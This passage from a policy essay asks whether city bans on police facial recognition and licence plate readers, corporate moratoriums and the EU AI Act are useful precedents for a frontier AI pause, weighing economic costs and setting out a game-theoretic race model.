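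Live use has produced more. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from its live deployments in the year to September 2025, after scanning more than three million faces. Officers might have found some of those people anyway, but the number is too large to dismiss. Live systems made far more mistakes when San Francisco and Boston passed their bans in 2019 and 2020, so the two cities have given up more than they could have known at the time. A ban on a technology that keeps improving sacrifices more each year, and so would a frontier pause.

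### Whether crime rises without it

The main evidence that facial recognition reduces crime comes from *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities*, published in the journal Cities in 2024. The researchers followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. Police forces adopted the technology in different years, which allowed a comparison known as difference-in-differences:

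effect = (change in crime in cities that adopted it) − (change over the same years in cities that had not)

Adoption of facial recognition was associated with lower rates of felony violence and homicide, but not with wider racial gaps in arrests for violent offences. The reductions were larger in cities that adopted it early, which the researchers take as a sign that the benefits grow over time.

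The method works only if the two groups of cities would otherwise have followed similar trends. The researchers tested this and found support for it, but a department that buys facial recognition may also hire analysts and install cameras at about the same time, and the software's estimated effect would then include theirs. The result for early adopters is also puzzling, since those cities spent years using software much less accurate than today's. Detroit's roughly 100 searches a year, in a city with more than 10,000 violent crimes, could not change the overall rate much unless criminals greatly overestimated how often police used the tool.

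Johnson and Johnson, two researchers at Georgia State University, argue from their own research that facial recognition "saves lives" when police apply it responsibly. But in an earlier study with a colleague, they compared 1,136 cities in 2016 and found that police use of the technology contributed to wider racial disparities in arrests, with higher arrest rates for Black people and lower ones for white people (Johnson, Johnson and McCurdy, 2022). Both findings could be true, because the earlier study covers a single year and is not limited to violent offences.

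Taliaferro's thesis tests whether the bans affected crime. It uses police records from 2017 to 2023 to compare eight Massachusetts communities that passed bans with others in a sample of 293. Of twelve crime measures, only vandalism shows a change that might not be due to chance, a rise of 4.2 incidents a month per 100,000 people. If the bans had no effect, a result at least this strong would still occur about one time in ten. Across twelve independent measures, the chance of at least one such result would be 1 − 0.9¹², or 72 per cent.

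The other estimates are too imprecise to show that the bans did no harm. The best estimate for robbery is almost zero, but the margin of error allows for a rise of nearly a third. A second test in the thesis compares crime just before and just after each ban in 14 cities across the country. In that test, vandalism rises over three days but falls over thirty, while robbery rises over both fourteen and thirty days. The thesis also gives conflicting dates for some bans, a year apart in Springfield's case, which could invalidate a comparison that covers only a few days. Four of the eight Massachusetts communities had no recorded searches before their bans, so unchanged crime there would show that the bans did little harm, but not that the technology is useless.

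*A Quantitative Analysis on Impact of Facial Recognition Technology on Chicago Crime* (Gao, 2021), another undergraduate thesis, compared Chicago with Milwaukee. Chicago police began using DataWorks Plus's software in 2013. Vehicle theft then fell relative to Milwaukee, but homicide, robbery and assault did not. Because the study compared only two cities, any other change in Chicago could explain the relative fall in vehicle theft.

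Even if the rise in vandalism is real, it costs little. A city the size of Boston would have about 340 more incidents a year. Taliaferro suggests the FBI's average loss from a burglary, $2,661, as an upper limit for the cost of each, which puts the total at roughly $900,000 a year at most. A murder that police could have prevented or solved would matter far more, but the bans are too few and too recent for anyone to detect such an effect.

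### Who paid

Police lost some leads and time. Vendors lost very little, since these cities were a small part of their market. The people who lost the most may have been victims of crimes that a search would have solved, but nobody can identify them because the searches were never run.

The bans helped people who would otherwise have been jailed because of a false match, and nobody can name them either. Some victims of false matches in cities without a ban are known. Taliaferro notes, for example, that Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 for his wrongful arrest. A typical false match costs a city less, since most never reach a court.

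The reply is largely right about the early bans, because councils gave up a tool that their police rarely used and whose value nobody had measured. A better test would be a city that gave up a tool it had come to depend on.

### San Diego turns off its plate readers

Automated licence plate readers photograph passing cars and store the plate, time and place in a database that officers can search. Like facial recognition, they raise the fear that the state could reconstruct anyone's movements, though they don't identify faces. San Diego had 500 of them on its streetlights, using software from Flock Safety, a company that links the records of many police forces. KOGO News' *City Votes To Turn Off 500 Flock Cameras* (2026) puts the agreement at $2 million a year.

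The council first approved the system in 2023 and renewed its support several times. A majority voted to keep the contract in mid-2026, five months before the council ended it, according to *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a report by the broadcaster KPBS that the campaign group PANA reposted. In October council member Stephen Whitburn, a former supporter, called for removing the cameras because immigrant families feared that federal agents were using them. On November 12, news broke that police had used Flock to track one of their officers and a domestic violence victim with whom the officer was allegedly having a relationship.

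Police said the rules allowed the tracking and that it was part of an internal inquiry, one of six misconduct investigations in which they had used the readers. Two more council members changed sides anyway, which gave opponents enough votes to override a veto. Mayor Todd Gloria had said in October that limiting the readers meant "making life easier for criminals", but he now promised not to use his veto. On November 16 the council voted 7 to 0, with two members absent, to end police use of the readers. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reports that the council also voted 5 to 2 to withdraw approval for the streetlight cameras, but kept dozens of other surveillance tools.

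By noon the day after the decision, every officer had lost access except two administrators who were winding the system down, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), reposted from the San Diego Union-Tribune. Flock confirmed on November 20 that it had disconnected its services. The hardware was still on the poles after the vote, according to the headline of KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026), but its supplier agreed to remove it for free. San Diego appears to be the largest American city to have shut off such a network.

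This is a stronger precedent than San Francisco's ban in one respect, because Raul Campillo, one of the members who switched, opposed a technology he believed worked. He called the readers "a proven tool" for solving serious crimes in the same statement that withdrew his support, but he no longer trusted the people using them. He asked for a suspension and an audit until police could show that their safeguards were adequate, so he might vote for the readers again. San Diego shut down about 3,000 earlier streetlight cameras in 2020 after similar protests, but approved the Flock system three years later.

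How much the police lost is uncertain here too. Flock claimed in 2024 that each extra camera per officer was associated with a 9.1 per cent rise in the clearance rate (roughly the share of crimes that police solve). Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026) found no such improvement in one of the most heavily watched American cities. Atlanta's police solved a smaller share of homicides and robberies in 2025 than in 2021, according to Jalopnik's *5,000 Flock Cameras Cover Atlanta, Yet The Police Are Resolving Fewer Crimes*, which summarises the same data. Their clearance rate for vehicle theft, the crime that plate readers should help with most, fell from 9.9 to 3.9 per cent by 2024, then recovered to 10.2 per cent. A wave of thefts of easily stolen Kias explains part of that swing, so Atlanta's record can't establish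 whether the readers work, but it does suggest that a city can switch them off without an obvious disaster.

### Providence and Fresno

Providence's council gave final approval on December 3 to a ban on the city's use of plate readers. One sponsor said that outside organisations had searched the city's Flock data millions of times, many of them without the required agreements (Providence City Council, 2026). The ordinance exempts systems used only for road tolls, parking access and certain traffic enforcement (Ahlquist, 2026, *Providence residents debate ALPRs at Council meeting*).

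Providence Mayor Brett Smiley has promised to veto the city's ban on Flock cameras. In Focal News' *Providence City Council Bans Flock Cameras* (2026), he credits the cameras with helping police find a stabbing suspect within hours and work on cases of missing children and fatal hit-and-runs. The council passed the ban 9 to 3, according to Focal News' *Providence Residents Divided on Flock Camera Ban as Mayor Smiley Prepares Veto* (2026). It needs ten of its 15 votes to override a veto. The council in nearby New Bedford, Massachusetts, overrode its mayor's veto 8 to 3, but the contract had already expired and the cameras had been off since August (Focal News' *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras* (2026)).

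On the day of Providence's vote, Fresno, California, also decided to drop Flock, but its council voted unanimously to replace it with another company, Axon. The city will get 88 plate readers in a five-year deal worth about $26.6 million, which also covers other police technology. *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents* (Morano, 2026) reports that residents had campaigned against Flock for almost a year and objected just as strongly to Axon's readers. The new cameras can't go live until the council passes rules on their use.

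| City | Vote | Plate readers before the vote | Position on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, California | 7–0 to end police use | 500, in use | Switched off |
| Providence, Rhode Island | 9–3 for a ban | Focal News counts 60, in use | Awaiting the mayor's promised veto |
| New Bedford, Massachusetts | 8–3 to override a veto | Off since August | Banned |
| Fresno, California | Unanimous for a new supplier | Flock's, in use | Axon's to replace them by February 2027 |

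Mike Karbassi, a Fresno council member, said he would not take the readers away from police because if a violent crime went unsolved as a result, "I don't want that on me." A politician who removes a working tool can expect blame for whatever follows, even if the tool would have made no difference. In San Diego, the misuse case meant that council members could now expect blame for keeping the cameras.

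### What a frontier pause would cost

A frontier pause would put far more money at stake than the bans did. Investors value AI companies mainly on the profits they expect from models that don't exist yet. A share sale in October 2025 valued OpenAI at $500 billion. If a pause had cut that by 1 per cent, shareholders would have lost $5 billion, about 2,500 times the yearly cost of San Diego's cameras.

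Only part of a fall in share prices is a loss to society. Some of a company's value may come from an expectation that it will take business from others, and if a pause stopped that competition, the others would keep the business. Society loses whatever the models prevented by the pause would have produced. But shareholders bear the whole fall, and they include future pensioners who have never thought about AI policy.

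Debt makes the problem worse. Companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres, and Meta alone sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025. Borrowers would have to keep paying interest during a pause, even if their shareholders were willing to wait, and specialised chips lose most of their value within about six years. A three-year pause would use up half the working life of a chip bought for training. Many of those chips could be used to run existing models, so the damage would depend on how much of the borrowing relied on revenue from better models. If that share were large, some borrowers would default and the losses would reach banks, insurers and pension funds. A pause of two or three months would do much less harm if lenders believed it would end on time.

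The loss of life from a pause could be a greater harm than the financial loss. A more capable model might help researchers find a treatment sooner. If that treatment would prevent 100,000 deaths a year and a pause delayed it by two years, 200,000 more people would die, though nobody could identify them. But a new drug would still have to go through years of clinical trials, and researchers would keep the models they already have.

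How much medical benefit would be lost also depends on how the rules define what must stop. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took far less computing than the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in the draft treaty on superintelligence. ESM3, a 2024 model that designs new proteins, took slightly more, so the treaty would have forbidden its training unless an exemption applied. Exempting specialised scientific models would preserve more of the medical benefit, but inspectors would have to check that developers weren't using the exemption to train general-purpose systems.

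These costs count against the argument from precedent, because no city has lost nearly as much money by refusing a technology. San Diego's council gave up a tool its police used, but this saved the city $2 million a year. A government that paused frontier AI would lose tax revenue and might have to rescue lenders. If it paused alone, it would also lose ground to China.

### Worth the cost, and politically possible

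Supporters of a pause can answer that a high price is no objection if the harm avoided is greater. On this view a pause is worthwhile when

reduction in the probability of catastrophe × loss if it happens > cost of the pause

When American regulators decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they value each death prevented at about $13 million. At that value, a disaster that killed all 340 million or so people in the United States would be a loss of about $4,400 trillion. A pause that lowered the probability of such a disaster by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $4.4 trillion to Americans alone, more than most plausible estimates of what a short pause would cost.

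The probability is the weak point, because nobody can reliably measure how much a given pause would reduce the risk. People who think the danger is imaginary would put the reduction at zero. A pause could even increase the risk if it handed the lead to less careful developers or let computing power pile up for a sudden jump when it ended. Deaths from delayed treatments also count against a pause, as they do in Carlsmith's calculation. A pause with large drawbacks could still be wise, and the small drawbacks of San Francisco's ban don't show that the ban was wise.

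Whether a pause is politically possible is a separate matter, because it depends on who would lose from it and how much influence they have. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each stand to gain little. A pause would impose heavy, immediate losses on a handful of AI companies and their investors, while its benefit would be a slightly safer future for everyone. By Olson's reasoning, the companies could defeat a pause that would leave most people better off, a problem the city bans never faced.

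Governments sometimes overcome such opposition by compensating the companies that would lose money. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion for its exit from nuclear power. Compensating the owners of frontier AI companies would cost many times more, and voters might object to rewarding firms for stopping something dangerous. But if a pause were worth trillions of dollars, a government could afford to compensate lenders and some shareholders and still gain more than it spent.

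The people who decide may also have personal reasons to accept the loss. As Grace argues, nobody gains by building a machine that they expect to kill them, so an AI executive might accept the loss if they took the danger seriously, but not if they dismissed it. In San Diego, one case of misuse persuaded council members that keeping the plate readers had become the riskier choice. They didn't need new evidence about whether the readers solve crimes to change their votes. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake would probably demand much stronger evidence, and it could afford to dispute whatever evidence there was.

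## Banning one use and stopping development

The facial recognition bans stopped some police forces from using a product that companies went on improving and selling to others. Similarly, when San Diego switched off its plate readers, Flock Safety lost a customer but kept its engineers, software and contracts with other cities. A frontier AI pause would have to stop companies from improving their models, so a critic can accept that the bans did what the councils intended and still deny that they resemble a pause.

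### Face search since the first bans

NIST, whose tests found racial gaps in false matches, also measures how often software finds the right person. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) appeared four months after San Francisco's vote and covered 203 algorithms from 51 companies and one university. In the main test, the algorithms searched arrest photographs of 12 million people. An algorithm from the Japanese company NEC failed to rank the right person first in about one search in 700, and one from Microsoft failed in one search in 400. Error rates had fallen roughly a hundredfold since 2010 because developers had replaced their older methods with deep neural networks.

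For at least 5 per cent of images, the 2019 software often ranked the right person first but scored the match so low that a human had to decide whether it was real. That is acceptable when a detective is reviewing a list of candidates, but not when a system raises alarms by itself. By July 2024, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), NEC's software missed only 0.15 per cent of the people it should have found, even under a strict limit on false alarms. The two tests differ, so these figures don't give an exact rate of progress.

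Vendors report further gains. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says it cut its errors in NIST's border test by more than 40 per cent in about a year, and Paravision says its identification errors have fallen by 90 per cent since 2019. Companies choose which results to advertise, but NIST's Patrick Grother also describes the gains as broad and durable. In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) reports an informal demonstration in which ten current algorithms searched for a 2004 portrait of him among pictures of 12 million other people. Using earlier and later photographs of him, they ranked the portrait first, with a high score, even when the search photograph showed him in full profile. Most or all of the algorithms still failed on a few poor images.

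Error rates still differ widely between groups. At one fixed setting, an algorithm in Grother's slides mistook one young man born in Poland for another about once in 24,000 comparisons, compared with about once in 1,550 for young men born in Ghana. Human checking may not solve the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* points out that the software is often more accurate than people and makes its mistakes on difficult images, where a reviewer may be unable to correct them.

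The number of developers grew too. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*, NIST had tested software from more than 100 developers by February 2023, about twice as many as in its 2019 report. No city council had tried to slow this research. Still, facial recognition is a natural place to look for evidence that refusing to use a technology tends to slow its development, and there is no sign of that effect.

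### Searches that city law does not reach

Eight months after San Francisco's vote, the public learned that Clearview AI, a New York start-up, had copied about three billion photographs from social media and other websites without asking anyone. An officer who uploads a picture to Clearview gets back similar faces with links to the pages they came from, so a search can identify people who have never been in a police database. San Francisco's ban already covered such searches, but many police agencies elsewhere signed up, and by 2021 Clearview claimed that more than 3,000 American agencies used its service. In 2024 it was among the companies that submitted new algorithms to NIST, according to Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition evaluations showcase accuracy gains, new developers*.

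A state privacy law restricted Clearview more than any city ban did. In 2022 the company settled a lawsuit that the ACLU had brought under an Illinois biometric privacy law. It agreed to stop giving most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its database, and to deny Illinois police access for five years. Police in other states could remain customers.

Members of the public can also search for strangers by face. Grother lists PimEyes, Eyematch and Lenso, websites that search for other pictures of the person in an uploaded photograph. A more harmless use is unlocking phones, and Apple claims that a random stranger has about a one in a million chance of unlocking someone's phone. San Francisco and Boston both had to allow for such phones in their laws, which shows how ordinary the technology had become.

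Federal use is a bigger gap in city bans. A city can't forbid federal agents to use a tool, because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme over local law. In 2025 journalists revealed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that lets officers photograph someone in the street and search government records for the face. The bans in San Francisco and Boston don't stop ICE agents from using it there. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) describes the system as border technology turned on protesters, activists and migrants.

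In 2026 ICE began to extend face scanning to local police. In June, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that the agency planned to offer potentially more than a thousand forces an app for checking a person's immigration status. *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (Raw Story, 2026) puts the number at over 1,200 police departments in 32 states and says that the app searches a database of 250 million records. Some local police already had access in June (Anderson, 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*). By October ICE was running 12 AI applications and linking data from its investigation and deportation branches (Kimery, 2026, *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands*).

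San Francisco's police couldn't lawfully accept the ICE app, so the ban still protects residents from facial recognition by their own police. It protects them much less from being identified by the government in general, which is what many of the ban's supporters feared.

### Portland, Rite Aid and the European Union

Some governments have banned more than police use, and Portland, Oregon, went furthest among American cities. It bans its own bureaus from using facial recognition and, since January 2021, has also barred private businesses from using it in places open to the public, such as shops, hotels and restaurants. A person whose face a business scans unlawfully can sue for damages or $1,000 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater. The rule exempts unlocking one's own devices, face detection in social media apps, and uses that other laws require. It applies only within the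 city, and a company in Portland can still develop facial recognition for customers elsewhere.

In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, reached a settlement barring the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security nationwide for five years. Rite Aid had used the technology in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, which led staff to follow, search or publicly accuse customers. Over five days, the system matched one stored image more than 900 times in more than 130 shops, from New York to Seattle.

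The order also required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. No American city ban on police use requires anyone to destroy the software. But other companies kept their own algorithms, and Rite Aid gave up little. It had stopped using the technology more than three years before the settlement, and it closed its last shops in October 2025, with most of the five years remaining.

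The European Union's AI Act covers the most people, about 450 million in 27 countries. Its prohibitions, described in AlgorithmWatch's *As of February 2025* (2025), took effect in February 2025. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions. Nobody may build or expand a face database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or surveillance cameras, as Clearview did. Employers and schools may not use software that infers people's emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's turnover.

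The exceptions for live police use are substantial. A country may allow police to use it to search for missing people and victims of trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. Police normally need advance approval from a court or an independent authority, but in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. The Act doesn't ban retrospective searches. AlgorithmWatch objects that the suspicion of any crime is enough to justify one, and that the Act's safeguards don't apply to systems used solely for national security.

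The rule on collecting faces comes closest to a development restriction, because it forbids people to build something. But developers can still train better matching software on lawfully obtained photographs. The Act does not cover research and development until a company puts a system on the market or into service, and AlgorithmWatch notes that companies may export systems that are banned within the EU. A European company could therefore lawfully develop and sell abroad a live surveillance system that no European police force may use.

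There has been little enforcement so far. Authorities gained the power to fine companies in August 2025, but no fine under these prohibitions is widely known. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament restricted LGBTQ events and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended them. Civil liberties groups argued that this broke the AI Act and asked the European Commission to intervene. Budapest's Pride march went ahead in June with very large crowds, before the legal question was settled. Privacy regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have been tougher on Clearview, fining it close to €100 million in total under older data protection law. Collecting the money has proved difficult because Clearview has no European office and disputes the regulators' authority.

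The restrictions that covered more people usually forbade less. San Francisco banned both live and retrospective searches by its own departments, while the EU banned only live searches by police, and allowed exceptions, in order to get a rule that binds 27 countries. An international AI pause would probably require similar compromises. Governments that wanted to halt all frontier research might have to settle for a ceiling on training, with exemptions for defence or medicine.

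### Britain builds a national system

Britain, by contrast, kept using live facial recognition despite early trouble with it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Police forces then wrote more detailed policies. In September 2024 London's Metropolitan Police adopted one that limits the cameras to crime or missing-person hotspots, security operations such as major events, and places where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will appear.

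Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, and Silkie Carlo, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged that policy in court. In February 2024 the system had matched Thompson with a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him near London Bridge and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court of Justice dismissed the claim in April because the policy contained enough rules to prevent arbitrary decisions. The judges stressed that they were not judging whether the technology was a good policing tool, and the claimants had not argued that it was unlawful in principle. If the claimants had won, the police could presumably have rewritten the policy again.

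The Metropolitan Police had meanwhile tried cameras mounted on street furniture in Croydon, in south London. According to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), more than 470,000 people passed them in six months and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. The force planned to put similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. In November Big Brother Watch (2026), the campaign group that Carlo directs, reported that 100 officers were testing handheld facial recognition.

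The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits the Croydon cameras with a fall in crime as well as arrests. It cites a police figure of a 10.5 per cent drop in the area from the year before, but doesn't compare Croydon with similar places that had no cameras. The government has put £11 million into tripling the number of camera vans in England and Wales. It promises a specific law and an independent watchdog that could, in extreme cases, seek a court order to stop a force from using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) says the law should let police "innovate in a repeatable and consistent manner".

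Legal limits on use can help a technology spread, as they did with facial recognition in Britain. Clearer rules resolved the Court of Appeal's objections and gave the police a firmer legal basis for expanding their use of it. A licensing system for frontier AI could have the same effect.

### IBM, Amazon and Microsoft step back

All these rules applied to people who used facial recognition or held the data. In June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, three large suppliers announced limits of their own within four days.

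| Company | Date | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | June 8, 2020 | Offering general-purpose facial recognition and analysis software to anyone | No end date |
| Amazon | June 10, 2020 | Police use of its Rekognition software to match faces | One year, extended in May 2021 "until further notice" |
| Microsoft | June 11, 2020 | Sales of facial recognition to American police departments | Until a national law regulates it |

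IBM's decision is the closest to a pause on development, since press reports said the company would also stop developing and researching the technology. But the decision applied to "general-purpose" facial recognition, which left room for exceptions. In 2023 journalists found that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with the Home Office for a biometric system that would include face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM replied that the system was not general-purpose and did not support mass surveillance.

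Amazon and Microsoft limited sales and use, not research. Amazon still let charities use Rekognition to look for trafficked and missing children, and its moratorium did not affect customers outside law enforcement. Microsoft's promise covered police departments but didn't mention federal agencies, and emails the ACLU obtained showed that the company had earlier tried to sell the technology to the Drug Enforcement Administration. Microsoft had presented its moratorium as a wait for federal legislation, but Congress has still not passed the law, so the moratorium has become open-ended.

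Other vendors already supplied most of the market, so there was little gap to fill. Microsoft said it had not been selling facial recognition to American police departments, and few forces are known to have used Amazon's. NEC, Idemia, Clearview and DataWorks Plus, which supplied Detroit, all continued to serve the police. In NIST's 2019 test, NEC's algorithm ranked the right person first more often than Microsoft's, so a police force that could no longer buy from Microsoft could buy a more accurate product from NEC.

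The three announcements show that restraint can spread quickly among competitors. Once IBM had acted, silence became awkward for Amazon and Microsoft, and each found a limit it could accept. But all three companies gave up very little revenue. They also knew that the police would still have the technology, so nobody could blame them for leaving crimes unsolved.

### Leaving a capability unused and keeping it from existing

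A use restriction forbids certain people from using an existing capability, while a frontier pause aims to prevent a new capability from being developed. The objection to the argument from precedent is that success at the first is poor evidence about the second, because each can succeed or fail independently of the other. San Francisco's ban can work perfectly even if facial recognition improves every year in Tokyo and Paris. A pause would have failed if AI models kept improving in the same way, even if nobody in San Francisco used them.

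The difference affects how much each refusal is worth. If a city stops its police from searching faces, residents gain some protection whether or not the next city does the same. Pause campaigners worry about the most capable model that exists anywhere, so the level that matters is

frontier capability = max(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ)

where *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the capabilities of each developer's best model. If one developer stops, the maximum stays where it was unless that developer was in the lead, and even then it is held back only until the runner-up catches up. When Microsoft withdrew from a market in which NEC had the more accurate product, the best software available to police stayed exactly as good as before.

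Meta, the owner of Facebook, showed how easily a company can resume a use after giving it up. In 2021 it announced that it would stop recognising people in users' photographs and delete the face templates of more than a billion people, but it kept the software that had produced them. Three years later it began using facial recognition again, to detect fraudulent advertisements that use celebrities' faces. Most people would find that purpose harmless, but a company that has kept a capability can quickly change its policy on using it, without the months or years needed to build it from scratch.

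The wider record of abandoned algorithms has the same limitation. Johnson and colleagues count a decision to stop designing or developing a system as abandonment, but most of the algorithms in their 40 cases had already gone into use. A few were abandoned earlier, including some that never got past the planning stage, and those are closer to a pause. But an organisation that drops its own plan doesn't prevent another from building an algorithm.

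A ban on use can also slow development, because companies would invest less in a product if enough customers were forbidden to buy it. The facial recognition bans covered far too few customers to have that effect. A worldwide ban on selling new frontier models would slow development, since developers rely on expected sales to pay for training. But like a halt on release, it would still allow a company with enough money to build models for its own use.

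### Fewer companies to bind

Supporters of the precedent can reply that a pause would be simpler in one respect. The United States has about 18,000 police forces, any of which can buy face recognition software, while only a handful of companies can train a frontier model. A regulator could identify them all, and their data centres are hard to hide.

This is a good reason to think that a pause is more enforceable than a ban on police use, but it rests on the number of AI companies and the equipment they need, not on the city bans. San Francisco's council succeeded because it was restricting its own employees, not because there were few suppliers.

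The effect of the company moratoriums on facial recognition did depend on the number of suppliers. They had little effect on police, who had dozens of other suppliers to choose from. If IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had been the only companies able to make the software, their moratoriums could have removed it from most American police forces within a year. That suggests voluntary restraint would do more in a concentrated industry, but it doesn't show that companies would restrain themselves. They would have more to lose, because each would be giving up a large share of a valuable market.

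The Montreal Protocol, which pause campaigners already cite, is a better precedent for binding a few producers. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's ozone-depleting gases, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments restricted production as well as use, whereas the city bans never tried to stop producers. DuPont came to support controls as it worked on substitutes it could sell. This comparison is also imperfect, because a frontier developer has no obvious substitute for a more capable model.

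### A narrow pause

The other reply is that a pause could be narrow, covering only the largest training runs or only the use of AI models to do AI research. Most people who work with AI would then notice no change in the law, just as most people in San Francisco noticed none when the city banned its police from using facial recognition. The history of facial recognition supports part of this reply, since lawmakers have found it easier to forbid one well-defined practice, such as live scanning by the police, than to forbid a whole technology.

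Narrowness weakens a training pause more than it weakens a facial recognition ban, however. A ban on live scanning protects people from live scanning even if detectives continue to search old photographs. A fixed ceiling on the number of operations used in training loses its force as methods improve. If better methods cut the operations needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, then after three years a run just under the ceiling could achieve what would take 27 times as many operations today. To stay effective, a narrow pause would need a falling ceiling or limits on research, and either would make it less narrow.

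A halt to automated AI research fits the analogy better. Like a city ban, it would forbid particular people to use existing software for a particular purpose. Because that purpose is building the next model, the restriction on use would also slow development, so the two kinds of restriction are not sharply distinct here. The bans therefore offer some support for the feasibility of such a halt, since they show that lawmakers can prohibit one use of a general technology and leave its other uses alone.

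The bans offer limited support for the feasibility of a pause because a city council controls its own police, while a government would have to restrict what private companies do on their own computers. It would also have to decide whether asking a model to fix a few lines of code counts as automated research. The Rite Aid order is a closer precedent than San Francisco's ordinance because a regulator barred one company from using software for one purpose for a fixed number of years. But Rite Aid had already stopped using the software when it agreed to the order, whereas a frontier developer would be giving up a tool it was relying on to build its next product.

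## Restraint with and without a foreign rival

When Boston's council banned facial recognition, it did not have to consider what New York or Detroit would do. A New York detective who finds a burglar with the software does Boston no harm. Boston's police may even gain a little from other forces' searches, since they can act on a match that another agency sends unprompted. But a country that stopped training more capable AI models while a rival continued could end up with weaker cyber defences, weaker armed forces and a smaller share of a very large market. A frontier pause could therefore fail even in a country whose public and government wanted one.

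American developers of facial recognition had Chinese rivals. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put three of them, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision, on a trade blacklist over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. The rivalry did not affect the city bans because the bans left American developers free to compete.

### A two-player example

Suppose two countries each decide whether to hold back or race to build more capable AI, and neither sees the other's choice in time to respond. The table gives one country's payoffs on an invented scale, where higher is better. Its rival has the same payoffs.

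| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

A country that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Racing is the better choice either way, so both countries race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't solve it, because each side gains by breaking the promise.

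A similar table for Boston would have two identical columns. If a ban is worth 3 to Boston and keeping the software is worth 2, both values stay the same whatever New York does.

If both governments come to fear that the winner of an AI race would lose control of what it had built, racing alone is worth less to each of them, say 2 instead of 4. A country that expects its rival to hold back now prefers to hold back too, because joint restraint is worth 3. Joint restraint is now stable, meaning that neither side gains by abandoning it alone. Fear of catastrophe therefore makes cooperation possible in this example, but not certain, because joint racing is also stable. A country that expects its rival to race still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

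The outcome then depends on what each country expects of the other. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is above one half. Assurance is whatever raises *p*, such as a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break or a first step the rival can see.

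Verification, or checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement, can also raise *p*, and it makes misplaced trust less harmful. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating rival early enough for the other country to resume work and end up with 0.8 instead of 0. Holding back is then worth 3*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*), which beats racing if *p* is above one sixth.

Good verification could sustain an agreement even in the original table, where racing alone is worth 4. Suppose each country holds back unless it catches the other cheating, and inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability *d*. A country that cheats gets 1 if it is caught, because both countries then race, and 4 if it isn't, so cheating is worth 4 − 3*d* on average. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, which is more than cheating if *d* is above one third. On these numbers, two governments could keep a pause going even if neither feared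 catastrophe.

Real governments may disagree about the numbers. If one believes that racing alone is worth 4 and the other believes it is worth 2, the first will race unless there is good verification, and the second will race too if it knows this. The two sides may also start from unequal positions. The leading country would give up some of its advantage, and the other might have to accept second place while the agreement lasted.

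### What the companies proposed in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. It says every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

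The employees were asking for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. Still, many of them stood to profit from winning the race, so their support suggests that fear had changed how some insiders saw the payoffs. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. Two wary rivals need it before either will risk holding back.

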